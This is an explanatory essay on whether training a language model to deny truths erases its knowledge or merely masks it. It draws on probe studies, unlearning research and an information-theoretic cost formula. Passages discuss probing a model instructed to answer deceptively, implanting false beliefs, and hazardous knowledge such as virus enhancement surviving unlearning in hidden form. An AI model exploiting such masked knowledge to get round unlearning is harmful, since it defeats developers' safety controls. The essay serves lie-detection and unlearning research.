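# Can a Model Be Made to Lose Its Knowledge of What Is True? The Argument from Capability

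## What it means for a model to know the truth, and to lose that knowledge

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Their developers can train them to stop making particular statements, including true ones. The argument from capability is roughly that developers cannot remove a model's knowledge of a truth without also making the model worse at prediction and reasoning, because those abilities depend on the same internal structure as the knowledge. If that is right, training a model not to state a truth will usually hide its knowledge without removing it.

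A developer who wants a model to forget how to make a virus more dangerous needs that knowledge deleted, because hidden knowledge can come back. But a researcher who wants to catch a model lying by inspecting its internals needs the model to retain knowledge of the truth, however training has changed its answers.

### Prediction, activations and probes

A language model receives a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, then runs every vector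 through a small neural network. The prediction depends only on the last token's vector at the last layer, so anything the model has computed about New Orleans must reach that vector to affect the prediction.

Developers set a model's parameters by training it. In pretraining, they feed the model passages from a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In fine-tuning, they adjust the parameters again, often by rewarding answers that human raters preferred. Pretraining rewards the model for matching the text, and the truth of the text does not directly affect the reward.

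Activations are the numbers that the model computes at each layer along the way. A linear probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that researchers fit to those numbers. To build one for truth, they run the model on statements whose truth they already know, record the activations h at some layer, and choose weights w and a constant b so that

σ(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also sorts statements that played no part in the fitting, then w marks a truth direction: a line through the space of activations along which true and false statements separate.

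Such a probe could in principle be picking up on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this for the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 by comparing their probes with a classifier that sees only the words. When fitted on comparisons of size ("larger than", "smaller than") and tested on Spanish-English translations, the word-only classifier scored 0.49, no better than chance, while the probes scored 0.97 on both the 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models. Transfer was much worse between some closely related sets. A probe fitted on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements scored 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model, getting nearly all of them backwards, and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

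### A working notion of belief

People can read information from a system that has no beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that a person can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They add that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a purely pretrained model are defective only if they predict text badly. A false but simple picture of the world would not be defective in such a model if it predicted the text well. On their account, the model may therefore have no beliefs at all, though fine-tuning that rewards truthfulness could give it some. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) is more skeptical and holds that any beliefs a model did have would be about statistical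 correlations between tokens.

Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this kind of scepticism confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans still track the truth in many matters because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Similarly, a model trained on prediction could track the truth because doing so helps it predict.

The argument from capability doesn't need to settle the deeper dispute, because what a model loses when a state is deleted depends on what the state does in the model and hardly at all on what it is for. As a working definition, a model's belief is an internal state that tracks whether a claim is true and that the model uses to produce its outputs. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. In this sense, a model knows that Paris is in France if it has that belief and the belief is true. *Do Language Models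 Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) uses "belief" rather than "knowledge" for a related reason. A model may contain a great deal of knowledge for its users, but the paper studies the model's own beliefs.

Some researchers define belief by behaviour alone. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does. That is a sensible definition for someone who wants to control behaviour, and there is evidence that behaviour has the right shape for it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 differently framed questions to models about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the culprit in the game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and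 Wilder then inferred a single number z for each case, standing for the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict answers that they had held back. For a yes-or-no decision the rule was

logit Pr(yes) = α + β·logit(z),

so that a higher z can only push the decision one way. For the most capable models the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, and for weaker models they did much worse. One number per case thus goes a long way. It does not reveal where in the network the belief sits, though, and a definition that stops at behaviour has trouble describing a model that denies a truth in every test while still holding it inside. The argument from capability is about exactly that possibility, so the working definition has to refer to an internal state.

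### Four criteria, and why use matters most

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that the beliefs a probe decodes be mostly true on settled questions the model should get right. High accuracy on one dataset is only weak evidence of this. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that scored above 80 percent on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

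Coherence requires that a model's beliefs fit together. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and its belief should stay the same when the claim is reworded. Coherence too is weak evidence by itself, because other properties, such as being something most Westerners believe, are just as coherent as truth.

Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this a practical requirement, since a representation that moves from topic to topic is of little use to researchers. Actual models only partly meet it. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual statements and in later layers for reasoning tasks, and that instructions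 in the prompt change them.

Use requires the model to draw on the representation when it works out what to output, as a person draws on a belief. Researchers test for this by intervening on the model's activations. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether "Paris is in France" is true or false, altered its activations along the supposed truth direction while it processed the question, and checked whether the answer got worse.

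The argument from capability depends mostly on this last criterion. If some layer of a model labelled every statement "true" or "false" with perfect accuracy, but no later computation used the labels, a developer could delete them without changing any output. This would hold even if the labels were also coherent and uniform, and easy for a probe to find. The argument has force only against removing structure that the model uses, and a successful probe does not show use. *Before the Choice* (2026) recounts a 2021 demonstration by Ravichander and colleagues that probes can score highly on properties a model does not need for its task. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer from the final layer on 74 percent of trials in which the model had just given a wrong one, compared with about 2 percent expected from guessing.

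In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a truth probe relies on also affect the model's answers. They took a published probe and the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, under instructions to answer factual questions deceptively, and split the model's activations into thousands of separate features. They ranked the features once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's True/False answer responded to them. The top 100 features on each list had 12 in common. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent. Much of what this probe relied on could therefore be removed with little effect on the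 answer. However, the experiment measured only True/False answers, and features that have little effect on those may affect other outputs, which is why it is much harder to show that a model never uses a piece of information than to show that it does.

### A fact, a field, or truth in general

"Knowledge of the truth" can mean knowledge of one fact, such as the location of Paris, knowledge of a whole field, such as European geography or virology, or a general feature by which the model marks statements as true or false whatever their subject. A model could lose one fact and keep its knowledge of the field and the general feature, much as a person can forget one address. Losing the general feature would be stranger, because the model might still associate Paris with France but have no internal mark separating true statements from false ones.

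The general truth feature may not be a single thing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) examined statements true by definition, by observation, by logic, within fiction and in ethics, along with several kinds of lying. It found some directions that separate true from false in every domain tested, some that work in only one, and some in between. Ying and colleagues then pushed the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along some of these directions while it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Most of the domain-specific directions improved its preference for the right answer, while the general direction worsened it. The effects were small, and Ying and colleagues suspect that their general direction mixes factual truth with the model's tendency to agree with users. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that the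 most general truth feature is the one a model relies on most.

### Masking, erasure and replacement

Suppose a developer trains a model to deny that Paris is in France. The model could end up in any of three conditions, or a mixture.

Masking stops the model from stating or using the belief in some contexts, but the belief stays in the model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes one way this happens, in which some neurons come to suppress the display of the target knowledge without removing it. In erasure, the information is gone, so nobody can read it from the model, the model cannot recompute it, and brief training on related material does not restore it. In replacement, a false belief replaces the true one, so the model might treat Paris as an Italian city and reason accordingly.

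The literature on unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge, makes similar distinctions. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removal, which targets the influence of data on a model's parameters, from suppression, which targets its outputs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reserves "true forgetting" for a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. A model could meet that standard and still know that Paris is in France. Even if it had never seen the sentence "Paris is in France", it would work out the fact from many others about the Louvre, the French parliament and the trains from Lyon. The definition of erasure therefore has to rule out recomputation as well.

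Each condition predicts different results on four tests.

| Test | Masking | Erasure | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question: "Is Paris in France?" | Denial, at least in contexts like those of the training | A guess, with France no more and no less likely than Italy | Denial, with Italy as the consistent alternative |
| Indirect question: "Whose parliament makes the laws that apply in Paris?" | Often France's | A guess | Italy's |
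| Truth probe | "Paris is in France" still registers as true | No probe separates the true claim from false rivals | "Paris is in Italy" registers as true, "Paris is in France" as false |
| Brief retraining on some related truths | Other truths about Paris return quickly, without being taught | The model learns what it is taught, at the pace of new facts | The model revises its false belief gradually; a sudden return of the old one points to masking underneath |

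If the model in the first row denies France, and only France, anyone could work out the right answer from its denials by elimination. A model that was really ignorant would treat all the countries alike. Training a model to deny a truth is therefore an odd way to make it forget, since the model has to recognise the true claim in order to deny it.

Indirect questions are more revealing because the training is less likely to have covered them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested models that had learned the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the claim. As a control, Hase and colleagues include questions whose answers should stay the same. If a model's belief about whether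 a viper is a vertebrate changes, its answer about whether a viper has a brain should change too, but its answer about whether a viper is venomous should not.

Probe results need more caution. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) concedes that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. A probe can also wrongly indicate that a model disbelieves an implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues note that quirks in the training documents may lead the model to represent the claim differently from ordinary facts.

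The retraining test works best on a whole field, because researchers can retrain the model on one part and test it on the rest. A single fact leaves little else to test, and a model retrained on where the Louvre is may infer where Paris is rather than recover it. A fair test would run the same retraining on a model that never had the fact and compare how quickly the two models learn it. The recovery must also be specific. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of small networks that suppress one of several overlapping features, counts a feature as recovered only if the network can again tell inputs that contain it from inputs that do not. By that standard, a retrained model that placed every city in France would not have recovered the fact that Paris is there.

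### The argument in premises

The argument from capability, in a reconstruction whose wording belongs to no single author, has four premises.

1. A model that predicts text well must track what is true.
2. The internal structure that tracks the truth also serves other tasks.
3. Removing that structure therefore harms those tasks.
4. Training that penalises certain statements while rewarding capability settles on the cheaper change, and the cheaper change is masking.

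The machine-learning researcher Collin Burns has made a case for the first premise. Hofweber and colleagues identify its weak point: models are trained to predict text, people write many false things, and tracking the truth helps only where it improves those predictions.

The second premise is an empirical claim about entanglement, the degree to which two functions or bodies of knowledge share structure inside a network. It could hold for truth in general but not for the location of one village, which the network might store in structure that nothing else uses. The third premise follows from the second only if the other tasks use the shared structure and the model has no other way to reach the same result. For example, a network with two copies of something can lose one and perform as before.

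The fourth premise concerns what training finds, which is separate from the effects of removal. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives part of the reason to believe it. It divides a model into a backbone, which computes the hidden representations, and a decoder, which turns them into output. If the decoder stops responding to information in the hidden representations, the amount that shows in the output can become very small. But the amount in the hidden representations depends only on the backbone and stays above zero whatever the decoder does, so suppressing an output never forces the model to erase anything. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, adds that true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which is hard at scale and may make the model less useful.

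Neither point settles why training would mask knowledge rather than erase it. The reason might be that erasure would reduce capability, as the argument claims. It might also be that masking takes a smaller change to the parameters, so training reaches it first even where erasure would not reduce capability. An experiment that finds masking therefore supports the fourth premise but leaves the second and third open. Evidence for those has to come from trying to remove the knowledge and measuring what else the model loses. Researchers can try this with unlearning for facts and fields of knowledge, and with concept-erasure methods for the concept of truth.

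The argument could support a strong or a weak conclusion. The strong one is that knowledge cannot be erased without damaging the model, which a single clear counterexample would refute. The weak one is that erasure does more damage the wider its scope, with the least damage for one obscure fact, more for a field, and the most for the general feature. The weak conclusion would survive if one fact could be erased with little damage, but erasing a whole field with little damage would be strong evidence against it.

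Both conclusions depend on what counts as damage. A model that has lost the location of Paris will also fail the question about whose laws apply there, and a developer would call that part of the removal. The relevant damage is the drop in performance on knowledge that the developer meant to keep. The strong conclusion is true by definition if that knowledge includes every consequence of the removed fact, and false by definition if it includes only what erasure happens to spare. The weak conclusion is harder to make true or false by definition, because it predicts that under any fixed rule for what to keep, the damage will increase with the scope of what the developer removes.

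## Why a good predictor would need to track what is true

Pretraining rewards a language model for giving high probability to what people wrote, including many false statements. The first premise of the argument from capability is that the model will still track what is true, because doing so improves its predictions.

### Burns's argument from usefulness

Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, argued for this premise in 2022 to explain why he expected researchers to be able to read truth from a model's activations. He observed that neural networks learn features that help with their task. Image models learn to detect edges, and language models learn grammar and sentiment. Sentiment is the closest parallel to truth. Given the first half of an angry review, a model should predict that the second half will be angry too, so detecting the tone helps it predict the text. Burns argued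 that a model given a run of true statements should likewise predict more of them, so detecting whether they are true also helps.

A small calculation shows when this works. Suppose that half of the text a model reads comes from careful writers, whose statements are true 95 percent of the time, and half from careless writers, whose statements are true 60 percent of the time. Before reading anything by a new writer, the model should expect a statement to be true with probability 0.775. After five true statements, the odds that the writer is careful rise from 1 to

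(0.95 / 0.60)⁵ ≈ 10,

and the probability that the next statement is true rises to about 0.92. The model can make this adjustment only if something in it registers that the five statements were true. It then needs the truth a second time, to work out which of the possible next statements should get the extra probability.

Hofweber and colleagues raised the worry that models learn from text full of falsehoods, which the calculation partly addresses. If all writers were equally reliable, the ratio in the brackets would be 1, and the truth of the earlier statements would reveal nothing about the later ones. So the premise depends on some writers being less reliable than others. Tracking the truth would help even with a writer who was always wrong, since the model should predict more errors. But if careful writers also use longer words and cite their sources, the model could recognise them by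 their style without tracking whether any statement was true.

Burns cared most about future models that know things no human knows. He imagined a prompt of questions so hard that only the model knows the answers, each followed by the correct answer. He predicted that the model would answer new questions of the same difficulty correctly, since a good predictor that has seen only correct answers should expect more of them. From this he inferred that the model would represent whether the text it had read was true. In his account, the model represents several kinds of author who might have written the text, and uses the truth of the answers so far as evidence about which kind did. For this to work, one of the possible authors must be truthful and have superhuman knowledge. No such author wrote any of the training text, and Burns allowed that developers might have to adjust the prompt or the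 training for his prediction to hold.

The inference from correct answers to a representation of truth is less secure. To detect that the answers in the prompt are correct, the model has to compare them with what it knows. If it then uses the result of that comparison, the result is a belief under the working definition. But the comparison might work only for questions followed by answers, so it need not produce a general marker of truth that applies to every sentence.

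Burns also assumed that the model does not actively obscure its representations. That seems a safe assumption for pretraining, which doesn't reward concealment, but less so for a model that a developer has trained against certain true statements.

### Truth as a means to prediction

Some researchers have argued that a system built to predict text cannot be tracking the truth. Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together with no model of the world. Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences.

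Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, answer both by distinguishing a system's goal from its means. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about the firms she invests in. In decision theory, an agent chooses by combining a utility function, which measures how much it wants each outcome, with a probability function, which measures how likely it takes each outcome to be. The agent cares only about utility, but it can't choose well without the probabilities.

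Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, because accuracy isn't always useful. They cite work in evolutionary theory showing that organisms gain an advantage in some strategic interactions by misperceiving the payoffs. In other settings, an organism does no better, or even does worse, if it learns about its surroundings before it acts. Language models plausibly face both situations. A model that expects the truth will badly predict a text that repeats a popular error, and beliefs about the world won't help it predict a text made up of stock phrases.

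One proposal is to study the latent variables a model uses, which are quantities that never appear in the data but help to predict it. Someone predicting the tosses of a bent coin might estimate the coin's bias and predict from that, though the only data are heads and tails. If a language model's latent variables corresponded to objects and events, that would be evidence that it has a model of the world. A sceptic could still doubt that such variables can be true or false.

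### What a capable agent's behaviour reveals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, agents that pursue goals must contain information about the world.

The environment has a finite number of states. In each state s the agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent always sees the current state in full, has at least two actions available, and chooses between them without randomness. Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. The theorem also requires the agent to be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best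 chance any agent could have. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's internals or training.

Given such an agent, an observer who can set its goals and watch its choices can recover every transition probability P to within an error of

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a robot's push opens a certain swing door, and the true figure is 70 percent. The observer asks the robot to turn left or right and then push the door 100 times. The robot succeeds if it turns left and the door opens at most 60 times, or if it turns right and the door opens more than 60 times. Success is far more likely after a right turn, so a competent robot turns right. The observer then repeats the offer with higher and lower thresholds, and the robot switches from right to left near 70. The observer has now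 learned how the door behaves from the robot's first moves, without looking inside the robot or touching the door.

The error shrinks as the agent gets better or its goals get longer. For an event with probability 0.5, an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1 on goals of depth 101 gives an estimate within about 0.07 of the true value. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, but on goals of depth 1,001, gives an estimate within about 0.03. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's competence assumption, but the average error still fell roughly as 1/√n as the depth n of the goals they mastered increased.

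The contrapositive of the theorem supports something close to the argument from capability. If an agent's choices imply a transition probability that is wrong by more than the bound, the agent must fall short of the required success rate on some goal. So an agent cannot lose its information about transition probabilities and remain as competent across the whole range of goals.

But the theorem still allows a competent agent to be ignorant of a good deal. For an event with probability 0.001, the first agent's permitted error is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent could be badly wrong about rare events. If two features of the environment change at the same moment, an agent can also achieve every goal without knowing which one causes the other. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that an agent whose goals all concern the next step can be optimal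 while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Pretraining scores a model one token at a time, so the main theorem does not apply to it directly. The main theorem fits better when developers have further trained a model for long tasks, such as writing and debugging a program.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. This brings the theorem closer to language models, which usually pick tokens at random from a distribution and receive only text. For agents that choose partly at random, the failure rate δ must be below one half, and the recovered probabilities are less accurate. Cifuentes also weakens the competence assumption, requiring competence only in choices between two sequences instead of any number.

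A model of transitions does not by itself label sentences as true or false. The robot in the example may have no language. To judge the sentence "This door opens more often than not" from the robot's behaviour, someone has to connect the words to states and actions and then check them against the probability. The theorem doesn't show that the agent contains anything that does this. It also doesn't show that the agent stores the probability anywhere as a number, since the observer reconstructs it from the answers to many questions. Richens and colleagues say their proof doesn't establish what the agent knows or that it uses the world model, for instance to plan. Their result is about information that the agent's behaviour must carry, whereas a belief in the working sense is an internal state that the model uses.

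### Is it enough to predict what people would say?

A model might be able to predict human text using only information about what people would write, whether or not it is true. For example, many people believe that the colour red enrages bulls, but bulls actually react to the movement of the cape. A model that predicts the popular belief will match much ordinary writing about bulls better than one that predicts the truth. Burns accepted much of this. He guessed that the truth-like features in the models of 2022 corresponded, very roughly, to just what a human would say is true.

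Coherence alone cannot tell the two apart. The probabilities of a statement x and its negation add up to 1, but Levinstein and Herrmann point out that if P(x) means "x is commonly believed", then

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1

holds as well. A search for features that behave this way can return "true and commonly believed" as easily as "true".

Burns expected hard questions to distinguish a feature for what a human would say from one for the model's own belief. If no human can answer a question, the first should be near 50-50, while the second could be far from it. The test is practical only if there aren't too many truth-like features to sort through. Burns thought there would be only a few, because it would rarely help a model to work out what a specific person, such as Bill Gates, would think of a sentence.

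One commenter on his argument thought that a network could contain an astronomical number of combinations of features that treat a statement and its negation as opposites. If the network represents d separate groups of facts, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject, or claims about climate change, and each group can count as true or as false, there are 2ᵈ combinations. The commenter added that if truth became useful late in training, the network would not have to build a new mechanism for it, since it could select the right combination of groups it already had. On that account, the network's representation of truth would consist of parts it also uses for other purposes, which is the kind of entanglement that the second premise of the argument from capability requires.

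Another answer to the objection is that what people write often depends on what is true. Burns gave the example of a model that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates. To predict next year's articles, it would need to forecast what will happen, and today's opinions would help only to the extent that they were accurate. Laboratory notes and football results also depend on the facts, because their writers record what they observed. The objection still applies to subjects on which few writers check the facts, because a model can predict that text well from common belief alone.

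Predicting what people say can also require a model to track both what is true and what they believe. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models short stories in which Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) had earlier found evidence of this separation inside models by examining attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between tokens. Many heads mainly encoded the view of an all-knowing observer, and a distinct subset encoded both that view and the character's.

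Steele and colleagues trace the separation to two mechanisms. One is a slot that holds the value, such as the colour, whether it belongs to Anna's belief or to reality. The other is a router that selects the perspective the question asks about. A companion web page, *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, gives figures for three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Transferring the slot's contents from a question about belief to one about reality, or the reverse, moved the model's readout 87 to 95 percent of the way to the transferred value. The router hardly carried over between the two kinds of question, with a score of at most 0.16.

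These models keep some distinction between what is true and what someone thinks, but they use the same slot for both. Damage to that slot should therefore also harm a model's ability to report people's beliefs, which gives some support to the second premise. However, the stories supplied their facts in the prompt, and a model may store facts from its training differently.

### Knowledge that never reaches sentences

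Burns also worried that a model might know a great deal about the world without ever working out whether a given sentence is true. He compared this to MuZero, which plays board games at a superhuman level using concepts that aren't connected to language. Similarly, a language model might use an excellent understanding of chemistry to predict laboratory reports, yet have no internal state that represents whether "This reaction releases heat" is true. Burns thought developers could probably fix this, because getting a model to consider whether a sentence is true seemed to him much easier than getting it to answer truthfully.

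Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said in a public reply that this worry concerned him most, especially for models whose training no longer ties them to human text. He agreed that a model shown correct answers to superhuman questions would probably continue with correct ones, and that it would then represent the truth, on a suitable reading of "represent". His main concern was how simple the truth would be to decode from the model, compared with the answer that scores best in training. The two answers agree when human raters know the facts, but when the raters are wrong, the best-scoring answer is the one they mistakenly prefer. An honest readout is very simple if truth is a single direction in activation space, but Christiano saw no clear reason why a model that understood things humans do not would represent sentences about them so simply.

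Christiano and Burns gave fairly similar odds. Christiano thought it more likely than not that telling the truth would be the simpler readout, at least for some time past human level. Burns put his own hypothesis, that a superhuman model would represent truth much as current models do, at about 75 to 80 percent, and guessed that Christiano might be at 60. Most of Burns's figure rested on the possibility that developers could easily modify the model to make the hypothesis true, which leaves less than 40 percent for a model that represents truth this way without modification.

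The first premise can hold even if truth is hard to decode. A model that represented truth in a complicated way would still be tracking it, and would still predict less well without that representation. Simplicity matters more for whether a developer can remove the representation. A developer can look for a single direction and delete it, but would have far more trouble finding and deleting something spread through much of the network. If Christiano's doubts are right, truth will be harder both to read from a model and to remove.

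### Belief-like representations in current models

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They fitted linear probes to the main stream of activations that runs through the layers and to individual attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. They also met the use criterion, since pushing the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the model did. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that held across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for individual heads.

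This is evidence that models trained to predict text come to have something like beliefs, as we would expect if the first premise is true. The result on use is the most important here. If pushing activations along a direction changes the output, the later layers respond to that direction. But the model might predict just as well without it, because the same information may reach the output by another route. Moderate coherence also fits a model that tracks the truth where this helps with prediction and does so less reliably elsewhere.

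In the preprint *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, the independent researcher Vicidomini (2026) asks how much of this information lies along a single direction. He used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair, he recorded the model's activations at the full stop and subtracted one set from the other, then found the direction along which these differences were largest. Reading the activations at the full stop matters because that token is the same in both sentences. When he read them at the last word instead, the direction partly reflected which word it was.

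He scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows his results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, alongside those of an ordinary linear probe that can combine many directions.

| Statements | Single direction | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts that the model knows | 0.938 | 0.989 |
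| 250 pairs from CounterFact, a set with many obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs mixing CounterFact with TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions | 0.638 | 0.841 |

For familiar facts, one direction captures nearly everything the probe can find. On the mixture, a single direction does much worse, while the probe does only slightly worse than on CounterFact alone. This suggests that the direction of truth varies with the material. Negation causes a larger failure. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences scored 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, so it got almost all the negated ones backwards. A direction that averaged over both kinds scored 0.954 on the negated sentences, so the model had information about their truth, but not along the direction that worked for affirmative ones.

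Vicidomini then measured 14 small models from several families and recorded how many of 200 CounterFact prompts each completed correctly. He claims that within each family, the gap between the single direction and the full probe narrows as models complete more prompts correctly, but his figures do not support this. In the Granite family, the model that completes more prompts has a slightly wider gap. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B completes slightly fewer prompts than the base version, but its gap is much smaller (0.007 against 0.098).

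In the same data, the single direction separates true from false more accurately in the Qwen and Granite models that complete more of the prompts. Among the Qwen models, its score rises from 0.705 for a model that completes 28 percent to 0.844 for one that completes 40 percent. We would expect this if the first premise is true, since completing a factual sentence correctly is a prediction task. But the pattern doesn't hold in other families. TinyLlama completes 31 percent of the prompts and its single direction scores 0.748, while Llama-3.2-1B completes 36 percent and scores only 0.690. Of the two Gemma models, the one that completes more prompts also scores lower. Even the Qwen results can't show that tracking the truth better makes a model predict better, because the models also differ in size and training.

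## How to calculate the cost of removing a true belief

The argument from capability holds only if removing a true belief from a model makes the model worse at other tasks that depend on that belief. Information theory gives a way to calculate the minimum harm that the removal does to prediction.

### The formula

Suppose a model is predicting the next token at one point in a text. Let T be the truth of some claim, Y the next token, and R everything else the model represents. The model's log loss on the token is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave the actual next token. The loss is 0 bits if the model was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave the token a 50 percent chance, and higher for less probable tokens. Pretraining lowers the average loss.

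A predictor that has only R cannot get its average log loss below H(Y|R), the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain Y remains for someone who has R. It reaches that minimum only by outputting the true probabilities of each token given R, as *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes. A predictor that has T as well can get down to H(Y|R,T). The cost of losing T is the difference:

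I(Y;T|R) = H(Y|R) − H(Y|R,T).

This is the conditional mutual information between Y and T given R. It measures how much T would still help predict Y if the predictor already had everything else. It is never negative, because a predictor can always ignore T.

Predictions can be scored in other ways, but there is a particular reason to use log loss here. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) looked for measures of how much extra information improves prediction. They required only that the measure not rise when someone re-encodes the outcome without discarding anything relevant. With three or more possible outcomes, only conditional mutual information meets this requirement, apart from the choice of units. With two outcomes, other measures also meet it, but the subtraction above still holds for log loss.

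### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A text contains claims, each followed by a marker's verdict, "correct" or "wrong". Half the claims are true. The marker writes "correct" after 90 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones. R contains no information about whether a claim is true or which verdict follows it.

A model with T assigns "correct" a probability of 0.9 after a true claim and 0.2 after a false one. Without T, the best it can do is assign 0.55, the overall frequency of "correct", after every claim.

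| Claim | Verdict | How often | Probability with T | Probability without T | Bits saved by having T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | "correct" | 45% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| True | "wrong" | 5% | 0.10 | 0.45 | −2.17 |
| False | "correct" | 10% | 0.20 | 0.55 | −1.46 |
| False | "wrong" | 40% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

T increases the loss when the marker makes a mistake, but the marker is usually right. Averaging the last column, weighted by how often each row occurs, shows that T reduces the loss by about 0.40 bits. Without T, the average loss on the verdict rises from 0.60 to 0.99 bits, almost as high as for guessing a coin toss. If the model has to name the more likely verdict, removing T lowers its accuracy from 85 percent to 55 percent.

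### What average loss hides

Suppose only 1 percent of the tokens in a body of text are like these verdicts, and T does not affect the loss on the rest. Losing T then raises the average loss by 0.004 bits per token. A developer who checked only the average loss would barely notice the increase.

If a task requires the model to get ten independent judgements of this kind right, it succeeds 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20 percent of the time with T and 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.3 percent of the time without it. Removing T barely lowered the average, but it makes the model almost useless for this longer task.

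Evidence from real models suggests that average loss is a poor guide to some abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that several groups found that models' perplexity on long texts, which is computed from average log loss, did not track how well they understood those texts. The relationship reappeared when Fang and colleagues counted only the tokens that were sensitive to context. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) puts these at about 9 percent of tokens. Perplexity on them had a correlation of about −0.96 with task performance, while perplexity on the other 91 percent had almost none. Common words also contribute much of the total loss. In *Paloma* (2023), 5 percent of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of it. None of this work was about truth, but average loss could easily hide a model's failure on a truth it rarely needs.

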